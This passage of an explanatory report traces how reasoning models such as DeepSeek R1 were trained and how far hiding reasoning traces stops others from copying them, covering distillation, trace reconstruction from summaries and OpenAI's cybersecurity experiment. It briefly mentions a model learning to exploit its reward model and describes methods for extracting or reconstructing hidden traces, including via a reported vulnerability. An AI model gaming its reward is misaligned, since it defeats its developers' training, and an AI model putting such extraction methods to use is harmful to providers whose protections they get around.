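| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After the large fine-tuning | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

All four stages together added less than two points to R1-Zero's AIME score, and R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. The stages helped much more with competitive programming and general requests. The cold start, in which the model imitated tidied-up traces, lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. R1-Zero had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability without being given any traces to copy, so that ability came from reinforcement learning.

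### Kimi k1.5's similar recipe

Moonshot AI trained the model described in *Kimi k1.5* before DeepSeek published its recipe, but the two methods were very similar. Moonshot also sampled groups of attempts, gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and compared that reward with the group's average. It did not divide by the standard deviation, so the attempts in the pen example would have had advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Like DeepSeek, it used no tree search, model to predict rewards, or process reward model. It put more emphasis on length, and found that performance kept improving as it let the model use more tokens, up to about 128,000.

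Moonshot's k1.5 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero that a laboratory can do without anyone else's traces, because Moonshot fine-tuned its model on a small set of long worked solutions before beginning reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's preview model had been showing its traces to the public since November, so Moonshot at least had access to some.

Moonshot also cites OpenAI's launch for the idea of reinforcement learning on a chain of thought, so its work drew on OpenAI's announcement, though not on DeepSeek's recipe.

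### Tree search and process reward models

DeepSeek tried two more complicated methods while developing R1 and gave up on both. One was to train with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to produce in bulk. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more computing power. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

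DeepSeek's other failed approach was Monte Carlo tree search, which divides a solution into parts, tries several continuations of each part and uses a second model to estimate which are promising. This works well in board games, where the number of legal moves is limited. Text has far more possible continuations, so DeepSeek had to cap how many the search explored, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The company also struggled to train a second model that could judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search. DeepSeek says its failures do not prove that either approach is hopeless.

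University researchers took a similar detour. In November 2024, Jinhao Jiang, Zhipeng Chen, Yingqian Min and colleagues reported trying to build an o1-like system with tree search and a reward model. In December, Min, Chen and others published *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, which they called a reproduction report. This time they started by fine-tuning a model on long traces from the preview models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had just released.

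OpenAI could have spared others some of this work by explaining how it rewarded o1. Publishing the traces would not have spared them that work, because the same kind of trace can come from different training methods. A passage in which a model writes "wait" and starts again could result from rewards for final answers, rewards for individual steps or training on the output of a search.

The detours also had causes other than secrecy. OpenAI itself had recommended process reward models in a 2023 publication, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that much of the research leading up to o1 had not worked out. Experiments on small models could also mislead researchers who had the right method. DeepSeek first tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves.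 DeepSeek saw clear gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, which few university groups could afford to train this way.

After R1's release, OpenAI gave a similarly simple explanation for its own progress. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it credited the programming results of o1 and o3 to more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

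### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's denial

Within ten days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated the charge on television and claimed there was "substantial evidence", though Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) reported that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said instead that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built on others' published work.

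"Distilled" could mean, for example, that DeepSeek used answers from GPT-4o to train its ordinary chat model, or answers and summaries from o1 to train R1. It could not have collected o1's hidden traces through normal use. Proof that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs would therefore be evidence of copying, but not that it had copied the hidden reasoning.

DeepSeek responded in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. But it denied intentionally adding such text in the last phase of pretraining.

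DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need OpenAI's examples.

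Peer review made the method much easier to check. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". But Guo and colleagues released only samples of their training data, so the referees could examine the method but not confirm that DeepSeek had used nothing else.

Two details in DeepSeek's account narrow the dispute. First, DeepSeek says V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. If that is right, the OpenAI-written text in the data came from earlier models, which did not write traces like o1's. That text could still have helped. DeepSeek says the large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in the data enables V3-Base to produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning can then select from.

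The other is the order of the training stages. R1's later fine-tuning reused examples from DeepSeek-V3's chat training, and DeepSeek does not fully account for where those came from. If OpenAI's answers entered R1 after pretraining, this is a likely place. But R1-Zero, which started from V3-Base and skipped that fine-tuning, already scored 77.9% on AIME. Copying could explain that score only if OpenAI's text entered during pretraining or DeepSeek misdescribed how it trained R1-Zero.

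DeepSeek tested the pretraining explanation on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025. Alibaba's own version, fine-tuned in the usual way, solved 7.9% and 4.6%. Leaked text from o1 cannot explain this gain. However, the final scores are low, and the result is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's failure to improve its own 7-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's extra training on mathematics may explain the difference.

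### Reproductions by other laboratories

Other researchers could test the recipe without DeepSeek's data by applying it to different models. They could compare their results with DeepSeek's own run on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, which scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after training with R1-Zero's method, slightly above o1-preview.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, an open project from early 2025, Weihao Zeng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on ten base models from several developers, ranging from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Most became more accurate and wrote longer answers, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to V3-Base. However, the training problems were much easier than olympiad questions, and the models performed far worse than o1.

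*Open-Reasoner-Zero*, by Jingcheng Hu and colleagues, confirmed that GRPO was not essential. They used a plain version of PPO, starting from Qwen2.5-32B, and slightly outperformed DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run in about a tenth of the training steps.

*DAPO*, by Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model. It also shows how much a published recipe can leave out. The team's first attempt with ordinary GRPO reached only 30%, and getting to 50% took several changes. These included discarding problems on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from them, and loosening the upper clipping limit so that the model kept exploring unusual continuations.

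These projects show that the method can produce a model at about o1-preview's level on this exam without traces from o1. They cannot show what DeepSeek did in private, and all of them came after R1, so the researchers knew which approach to try. None reached o1's 79.2%, so DeepSeek's own run is the main evidence that the method works at that level. Many also relied on Qwen models, whose training data may contain text from other language models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that results on some Qwen models do not carry over to other families.

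As part of a study of defences against model copying, Javaheri and colleagues used the problems and software from *SimpleRL-Zoo* to train a range of small models, either by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a larger model that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave higher average accuracy on three sets of maths problems in every case but one. DeepSeek had found the opposite at 32 billion parameters, where a model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, against 47.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Much of the difference between the two findings is probably due to the teacher models, since R1 was far stronger than the 14-billion-parameter model that taught most of the students in the later experiment.

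Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone in smaller models, the only ones on which they had the budget to test the combination. Distillation taught the student model to solve a wider range of problems at least occasionally, which gave reinforcement learning more successful attempts to build on. A developer that had rediscovered the reinforcement learning method could therefore still gain from another model's traces.

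## Learning from developers who published their traces

A developer could skip much of the work of reinforcement learning by training its model on traces from another company's model. OpenAI hid its traces, but from late 2024 anyone could read those from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google. Researchers used them to train models that roughly matched o1-preview on mathematics exams, spending less than $500 on computing for the final training. Experiments also suggest that most of what a student model learns comes from the trace, which is a strong reason to hide it. But hiding it achieves little while another developer publishes traces from a similar model.

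### Why one open developer is enough

Suppose two companies have reasoning models of about the same ability, and only one hides its traces. Anyone who wants traces to train on will use the other company's. The first company then withholds only what a student model could have learned from its traces but can't learn from the published ones, which is probably little because the models are similar. How much any capable developer can protect by hiding its traces therefore depends on how much the most open one publishes.

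Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview within 76 days of OpenAI's release of o1-preview. People could then generate as many reasoning traces as their hardware allowed.

DeepSeek also removed most of the legal doubt about training on R1's outputs. Closed developers generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing products, although Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that they have seldom enforced this. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and changed its terms to let customers train other models on outputs from its API. Its press release (in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*) said that the API also gave developers the chain of thought.

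### How training on traces works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect problems, mostly in mathematics, programming and science.
2. Give each problem to the teacher and save its whole trace and its answer.
3. Discard attempts that end in a wrong answer, by comparing them with a reference answer or by running the code.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict every token of the saved text.

In the last step, training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

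L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's text, and p is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. In the trace about packs of pens, the teacher guesses 13 and then writes "Check 17 first". If the student gives "Check" a probability of 0.05, the word adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the word adds only about 0.5, and the student becomes more likely to check its guesses as the teacher does.

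Unlike reinforcement learning, this works even on problems that the student never solves, because a trace gives it something to learn at every token.

### From 1,000 examples to 1.2 million

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published one of the first complete recipes for training a reasoning model in early January 2025, about six weeks after Alibaba released QwQ. *Sky-T1* reports that the team collected 17,000 examples from QwQ, discarded wrong answers and used GPT-4o-mini to tidy the format. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model, for 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. NovaSky's quoted cost of $450 covers only this final run, not generating the traces or running earlier experiments.

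In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples. They gathered 59,029 questions and obtained a trace for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API still returned them. They removed questions that ordinary models could already answer, then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would have cost about $20 at the rate NovaSky paid. Training on all 59,000 took more than 50 times as much computing, and the resulting model answered one more AIME question correctly. Training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results, so the team needed the large collection to select from.

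DeepSeek worked on a larger scale. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Four were Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained these smaller models using only next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek described the two largest as on par with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores support this. It solved 72.6% of AIME 2024, compared with 70.0% for o1-mini, and 62.1% of GPQA Diamond, compared with 60.0%.

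Others soon built their own collections from R1's traces, and by May 2025 there were enough for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the most systematic effort, *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In most of them, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B, the successor to Alibaba's preview. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat the model of that size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by 12.4 points on average across 12 tests.

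In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (January 2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud reported similar results with a smaller student. They trained DASD-4B-Thinking, which has 4 billion parameters, on 448,000 examples. OpenAI, which had hidden o1's traces, had released their teacher, gpt-oss-120b, as an open-weight model whose traces anyone could read.

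Yan and colleagues argue that the student should learn the range of solutions a teacher might write, so they changed how they sampled the traces. They began with the teacher's more predictable solutions and moved on to more varied ones. They also favoured solutions containing sentences to which the teacher assigned a high probability and the student a low one. Finally, they had the student start some solutions and the teacher finish them, so that the student would learn to continue from its own text. The first stage raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 47.4% to 74.0%, the second raised it to 83.0%, and the last added only 0.3 points.

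The table gives scores before and after training on traces. The s1 scores were measured without a technique Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, in which software stops the model from ending its trace and adds the word "Wait". With it, s1 answered two more AIME questions correctly.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | Teacher's AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
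| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7% → 43.3% | 50.0% | 45.5% → 56.8% |
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 60.0% | 49.0% → 56.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | – → 72.6% | 79.8% | – → 62.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | 15.0% → 69.0% | – | 24.6% → 53.7% |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | gpt-oss-120b | 448,000 | – → 88.5% | – | 62.5% → 68.4% |

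Developers could train on traces without first discarding those with wrong answers. In s1's dataset, 53.6% of the traces reached a correct answer, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering answers and found that none clearly beat keeping everything. Developers who copy traces can therefore use questions whose answers nobody has checked, which isn't possible in reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

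### How much of the lesson is in the trace

These projects trained on traces and answers together, so they do not show which of the two the student models learned from. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distilling the Essence*. Their students read each problem, trace and answer in full, but training scored their predictions only on selected parts. They compared six combinations, using three teacher-student pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two datasets of R1's traces.

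Student models trained to predict only the answer scored lowest on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and training them to predict the problem as well helped a little. Every combination that included the trace scored much higher, and training on the trace alone worked nearly as well as training on the problem, trace and answer together. This is probably because the answer mostly repeats the trace. In 89 of 100 examples sampled from one dataset, a judge model classified the trace as already containing everything of substance in the answer.

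Traces are also about four times as long as the answers in that dataset, so some of their advantage may come from length. But another of the team's experiments shows that content matters too. Students trained on only the first half of each example kept about 91% of the accuracy of those trained on the whole, while students trained on the second half, with a similar number of tokens, did far worse. The teacher usually first reached the right answer around the middle of the text, and much of what followed was checking and restating.

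The masking experiment tests the effect of hiding traces only indirectly. In the answer-only condition, the student learned to write an answer when given the teacher's trace, but had to produce its own trace when tested. A copier who never had the trace would train the student to go straight from problem to answer, which might work better or worse. The experiment also covered only mathematics and one family of models. Half of its training signal came from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which closed developers do not normally supply in full. This last limitation matters less, because in one test a student trained without those probabilities still scored 18.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 19.8% with them.

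Even so, this is the best evidence in favour of withholding traces. The trace seems to hold most of what makes copying worthwhile, and training on it takes little data or time. A thousand traces and half an hour of fine-tuning gave an ordinary model roughly o1-preview's score on AIME 2024. The copier needs no training recipe and no way to check answers. For smaller models, copying can even beat reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek found when it tried both at 32 billion parameters.

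The same traces can also train more than one model. Yan and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on examples they had selected for their 4-billion-parameter student, and the larger model solved 86.7% of AIME 2025. Once someone has published a set of traces, its original owner cannot realistically withdraw it.

Better traces can also produce a better student model. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions. Retraining on these traces raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 50.0%. If that pattern holds for the most capable models, the strongest model's traces are the most worth hiding. A follower would have had to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning or train on only answers and summaries if every capable developer had hidden its traces.

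### What copying does not transfer

Training on another model's traces works best when the student model is already strong. NovaSky saw only modest gains in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which often repeated themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters barely improved. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model acquires the ability to reason from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and that 1,000 traces merely activate it. Small models have since become much better at learning from traces. DASD-4B-Thinking succeeded with 4 billion parameters, but its starting model could already solve nearly half the problems in AIME 2025.

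A newcomer cannot catch up with traces alone. It also needs a good base model, which costs far more to train than to fine-tune. Alibaba and Meta had already given such models away, so this requirement stopped few people who wanted a small or medium-sized reasoning model.

Student models also seldom outperform their teachers. In all three cases in the table where the teacher's AIME score is known, the student scored lower. Sky-T1 appeared to beat QwQ on GPQA Diamond, 56.8% to 52.5%, but Alibaba reported 65.2% for QwQ. A company that relies on this method alone will therefore tend to stay behind the best model whose traces it can read. To surpass that model, it needs something else, such as its own reinforcement learning.

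The strongest model is not always the best teacher, though. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Chen and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student learned about as much from an 8-billion-parameter teacher as from one four times that size. For small students, then, losing access to the best model's traces may do little or no harm. Neither experiment tested students anywhere near the size of the leading models, and students that large might benefit more from a stronger teacher.

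Models trained on traces of mathematical reasoning learn habits of work much better than facts. DASD-4B-Thinking gained 36 points on AIME 2025 but only 6 on GPQA Diamond, which Yan and colleagues say depends heavily on knowledge stored in the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not consistently make models more accurate on 1,000 factual questions, and sometimes made them hallucinate more. OpenThinker3-7B shows the same limit. It scored 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, while the ordinary model it was trained from scored 12.7%.

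The headline scores can also make a student look more capable than it is. The AIME 2024 test set has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. NovaSky and Muennighoff's team started from the same model, but NovaSky reported its score before training as 16.7% and Muennighoff's team reported 26.7%, a difference of three questions. Muennighoff's team also lists DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6% in one comparison and 58.3% in another.

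The original s1 solved half of AIME 2024 but only 26.7% of AIME 2025, which took place after its release. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its medium setting, dropped much less, from 75.8% to 70.4%. NovaSky claimed that Sky-T1 "performs on par with o1-preview", but on science questions it scored 56.8% to o1-preview's 75.2%. These cheap projects reproduced the most visible skill of a reasoning model, but not all of its abilities.

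### After Google and Anthropic withdrew their traces

When Google and Anthropic replaced raw traces with summaries in May 2025, researchers lost two teacher models. Gemini was easy to replace. For the later version of s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had already switched from Gemini to R1 within a week, and their results improved. They also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thinking was then visible, and found it a worse teacher than R1, but did not publish the scores.

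Researchers still had plenty of sources of traces. R1 and QwQ were open-weight, so their developers could not have withdrawn them. Stronger teachers became available with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in April 2025, DeepSeek's update to R1 in May, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August. Researchers could also download millions of traces that others had collected. Nvidia used about 30 million examples from the updated R1 to train OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B.

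Open work did not visibly slow down. Guha and colleagues published OpenThinker3-7B in June 2025, after both withdrawals, and reported that it was the best model of its size with public training data. It solved 53.3% of AIME 2025. Nvidia's model of the same size reached 78.2%, and by January 2026 the smaller DASD-4B-Thinking had reached 83.3%. Much of this progress came from better starting models. Before training on traces, the starting model for OpenThinker3-7B solved 8% of that exam, and the one for DASD-4B-Thinking solved 47.4%. These results don't suggest that a shortage of traces was holding open projects back, though those projects might have advanced faster still with newer Claude and Gemini traces.

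Developers did come to depend on different companies. In *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Olmo draws on both open and closed models. Lambert was arguing against American rules that might cut off access to the Chinese models, and estimated that widely used replacements would take at least six months to build. Hiding traces would become a much stronger barrier if the few companies that release capable open-weight models stopped doing so. Existing models would remain available, but their traces would become less useful as closed models moved further ahead.

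## Learning from summaries and answers when the trace is hidden

Companies that hide their models' traces still have to show customers the answers, and many also show summaries. Student models trained directly on these answers and summaries learn little, and some get worse. Researchers have had better results by using another model to reconstruct the missing traces. On maths problems, small models learned about as much from reconstructed traces as from real ones once they had also gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that full traces kept an advantage over plain summaries in longer programming and security work, but it did not compare them with reconstructed traces.

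### Why summaries and answers teach badly by themselves

A student that imitates a summary like the one in the pen example learns to announce a plan and then state an answer.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that fine-tuning on summaries and answers lowered two models' math scores. They collected summaries and answers for 10,000 problems from GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that returns summaries but not traces, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 71.2% to 19.8%, and Llama's from 42.1% to 16.4%.

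Llama fell to 13.0% when it trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, but scored 44.0% after training on answers from R1. Wrong answers can't explain the drop, because GPT-5.4 mini solves 91.4% of MATH500 and is about as accurate as R1. The form of the text probably matters more. A student model that learns to answer tersely may stop writing out steps it still needs.

### Reconstructing a trace

Explaining a known answer is easier than finding it. Someone who knows that the answer to the pen problem is 17 can check that 17 is impossible and that 18, 19, 20 and 21 all work, then write this up as if they had discovered it. The explanation would lack the real trace's premature guess of 13, but a student could still learn the method from it.

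Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden traces from summaries and answers. They took public traces from an open model, had another model summarise them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to recover the original traces. They used the usual loss for training on traces, but added the summary and answer to the model's input. They then gave this reconstructor a closed model's summaries and answers, and trained students on the traces it wrote. They also trained a second reconstructor that worked from answers alone.

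The first comparison of reconstructed traces with real ones treated R1 as if it were closed. The reconstructor learned from a far weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 32.6% on JEEBench, the Indian entrance-exam questions, against R1's 87.1%. The reconstructor's traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's own, and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared words. A model asked to write the traces without being trained to do so produced about 1,000 tokens per trace and scored 35.

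The table shows how the students did after training on each kind of material.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and R1's answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
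| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Traces reconstructed from summaries and answers | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Reconstruction from summaries and answers beat every other method that a copier without the real traces could have used. On JEEBench, real traces raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points and reconstructed ones raised it by 8.0, about half as much. Reconstructed traces gave Llama about half the benefit of real ones on MATH500 and all of it on JEEBench. Qwen's MATH500 scores are less informative, since even real traces raised them by only one point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimised the model for that test.

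Reconstruction helped much less without the summaries, adding only 1.4 points to Qwen's JEEBench score and 2.7 to Llama's MATH500 score. A provider that shows no summary may therefore gain real protection against a copier that has only weak public traces to learn from.

However, the test somewhat favoured reconstruction. DeepSeek had distilled the weak model from R1, so the reconstructor was learning from traces similar in style to those it had to imitate. Those trying to copy a closed model may not have access to such a closely related model.

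### Copying GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues then turned to GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces they could not see. Its summaries were fairly detailed, with a median length of about 592 tokens, and the hidden traces were typically about four times as long. The researchers styled their practice summaries to resemble GPT-5.4 mini's summaries.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
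|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Reconstructed traces, reconstructor trained on the weak model | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| Reconstructed traces, reconstructor trained on R1 | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 16.6% |
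| R1's public traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed traces and 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Most of that 36-point difference arose because training on summaries and answers lowered Llama's score. Compared with the original model, Llama scored 10.3 points higher after training on reconstructed traces and 17.5 points higher after training on R1's public traces, which did not require GPT-5.4 mini.

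R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on both tests, so a student model could gain little from the closed model that it could not gain from R1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect reconstruction to be most useful when the closed model is much stronger than any open one, which is also when providers most want protection. Their evidence is indirect. When the reconstructor had learned only from the weak model, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench, well above the 19.7% it reached on the weak model's own traces but only 3.3 points above its untrained score. Llama barely improved on its untrained score.

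Reconstruction did not help with programming. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen scored 28.9% both before and after training on the better reconstructor's traces, while Llama fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. Llama also got worse when it trained on R1's real traces, so reconstruction is not the only cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the traces resembled mathematical working too closely and did not suit the test's answer format.

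Still, the cost would not stop anyone from trying, since the 10,000 responses cost $173, excluding training. With 15,000 responses, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench, and the experiments had not yet used collections as large as those in open projects.

### After reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models right after fine-tuning. A serious competitor would probably continue with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether real traces still give an advantage after this training.

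They used a simpler method than Zhang and colleagues. Their reconstructor was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training. In the first experiment, the teacher was an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they could compare students trained on its full traces with students trained only on reconstructions. The summaries described each step and gave the main intermediate results but left out the full derivations. Every student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model.

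Right after fine-tuning, students trained on the reconstructed traces did worse than the other group. After reinforcement learning, the two groups did about equally well on MATH500 and Minerva, two sets of maths problems, and both beat a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. Even clumsy traces may be enough, because reinforcement learning can improve a student that only occasionally succeeds.

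The researchers repeated the experiment with three closed models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they obtained the hidden traces for comparison through a vulnerability that they had reported to the companies. On the harder problems, training on reconstructed traces again worked about as well as training on real ones. Google had already fixed the flaw in Gemini, so the researchers could not make this comparison for it.

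The useful information must have come from the closed models' output, not from the reconstructor. When the reconstructor wrote traces without seeing any summaries, students trained on them did no better after reinforcement learning than students that had not copied any traces.

These results cover only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues also avoided the providers' strongest models, partly for safety reasons. The small student also made differences hard to detect. With the open teacher, it scored 14.8% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning alone and 19.4% when it first trained on full traces. Because full traces added less than five points, reconstructed traces could lose a good share of that benefit without a visible drop in the score.

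The hidden traces were also short, so a summary can keep most of their content. The median for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 175 tokens, or 430 at the highest effort setting. After a second round of training on harder problems, the open teacher's students that had full traces moved slightly ahead.

### OpenAI's experiment with longer work

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI reported a result that supports hiding traces. A section of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues for protecting exact reasoning traces to limit the spread of cybersecurity abilities. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reproduced the figures, in which the success rate of attacks to extract reasoning fell from 54% to 0.2% in internal tests.

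The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had released in September. It worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers see and the other on the full traces. Both then went through light reinforcement learning.

OpenAI tested them before and after that last stage. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cybersecurity skill. The scores below are for the largest amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, about 520,000 tokens by its weighted count.

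| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the difference on one test and widened it on the other. The training tasks were defensive, while ExploitBench tests an ability that attackers also want. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces, even from authorised work, could give a student model skills beyond the original tasks.

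After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries still reached 73% of the trace-trained student's score on ExploitBench and 80% of its score on SEC-bench Pro. Without scores for a student trained on neither summaries nor traces, it is hard to know how much of this performance came from the summaries and how much came from the starting model and its later training.

Training on full traces did not produce the better student at every setting. When OpenAI limited both students to about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%.

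### Why the two results differ

The length of the work is probably the main reason. Claude's hidden traces in the maths experiment were a few hundred tokens long, whereas OpenAI's students could use half a million. In a task that long, a model has to remember what it has tried, decide when to abandon an approach and interpret unexpected results from its tools. A summary can include these decisions but has little room to show how the model reached them. OpenAI's reversal at 16,000 tokens fits this explanation, since a student that has learned to work at length may run out of tokens before it finishes.

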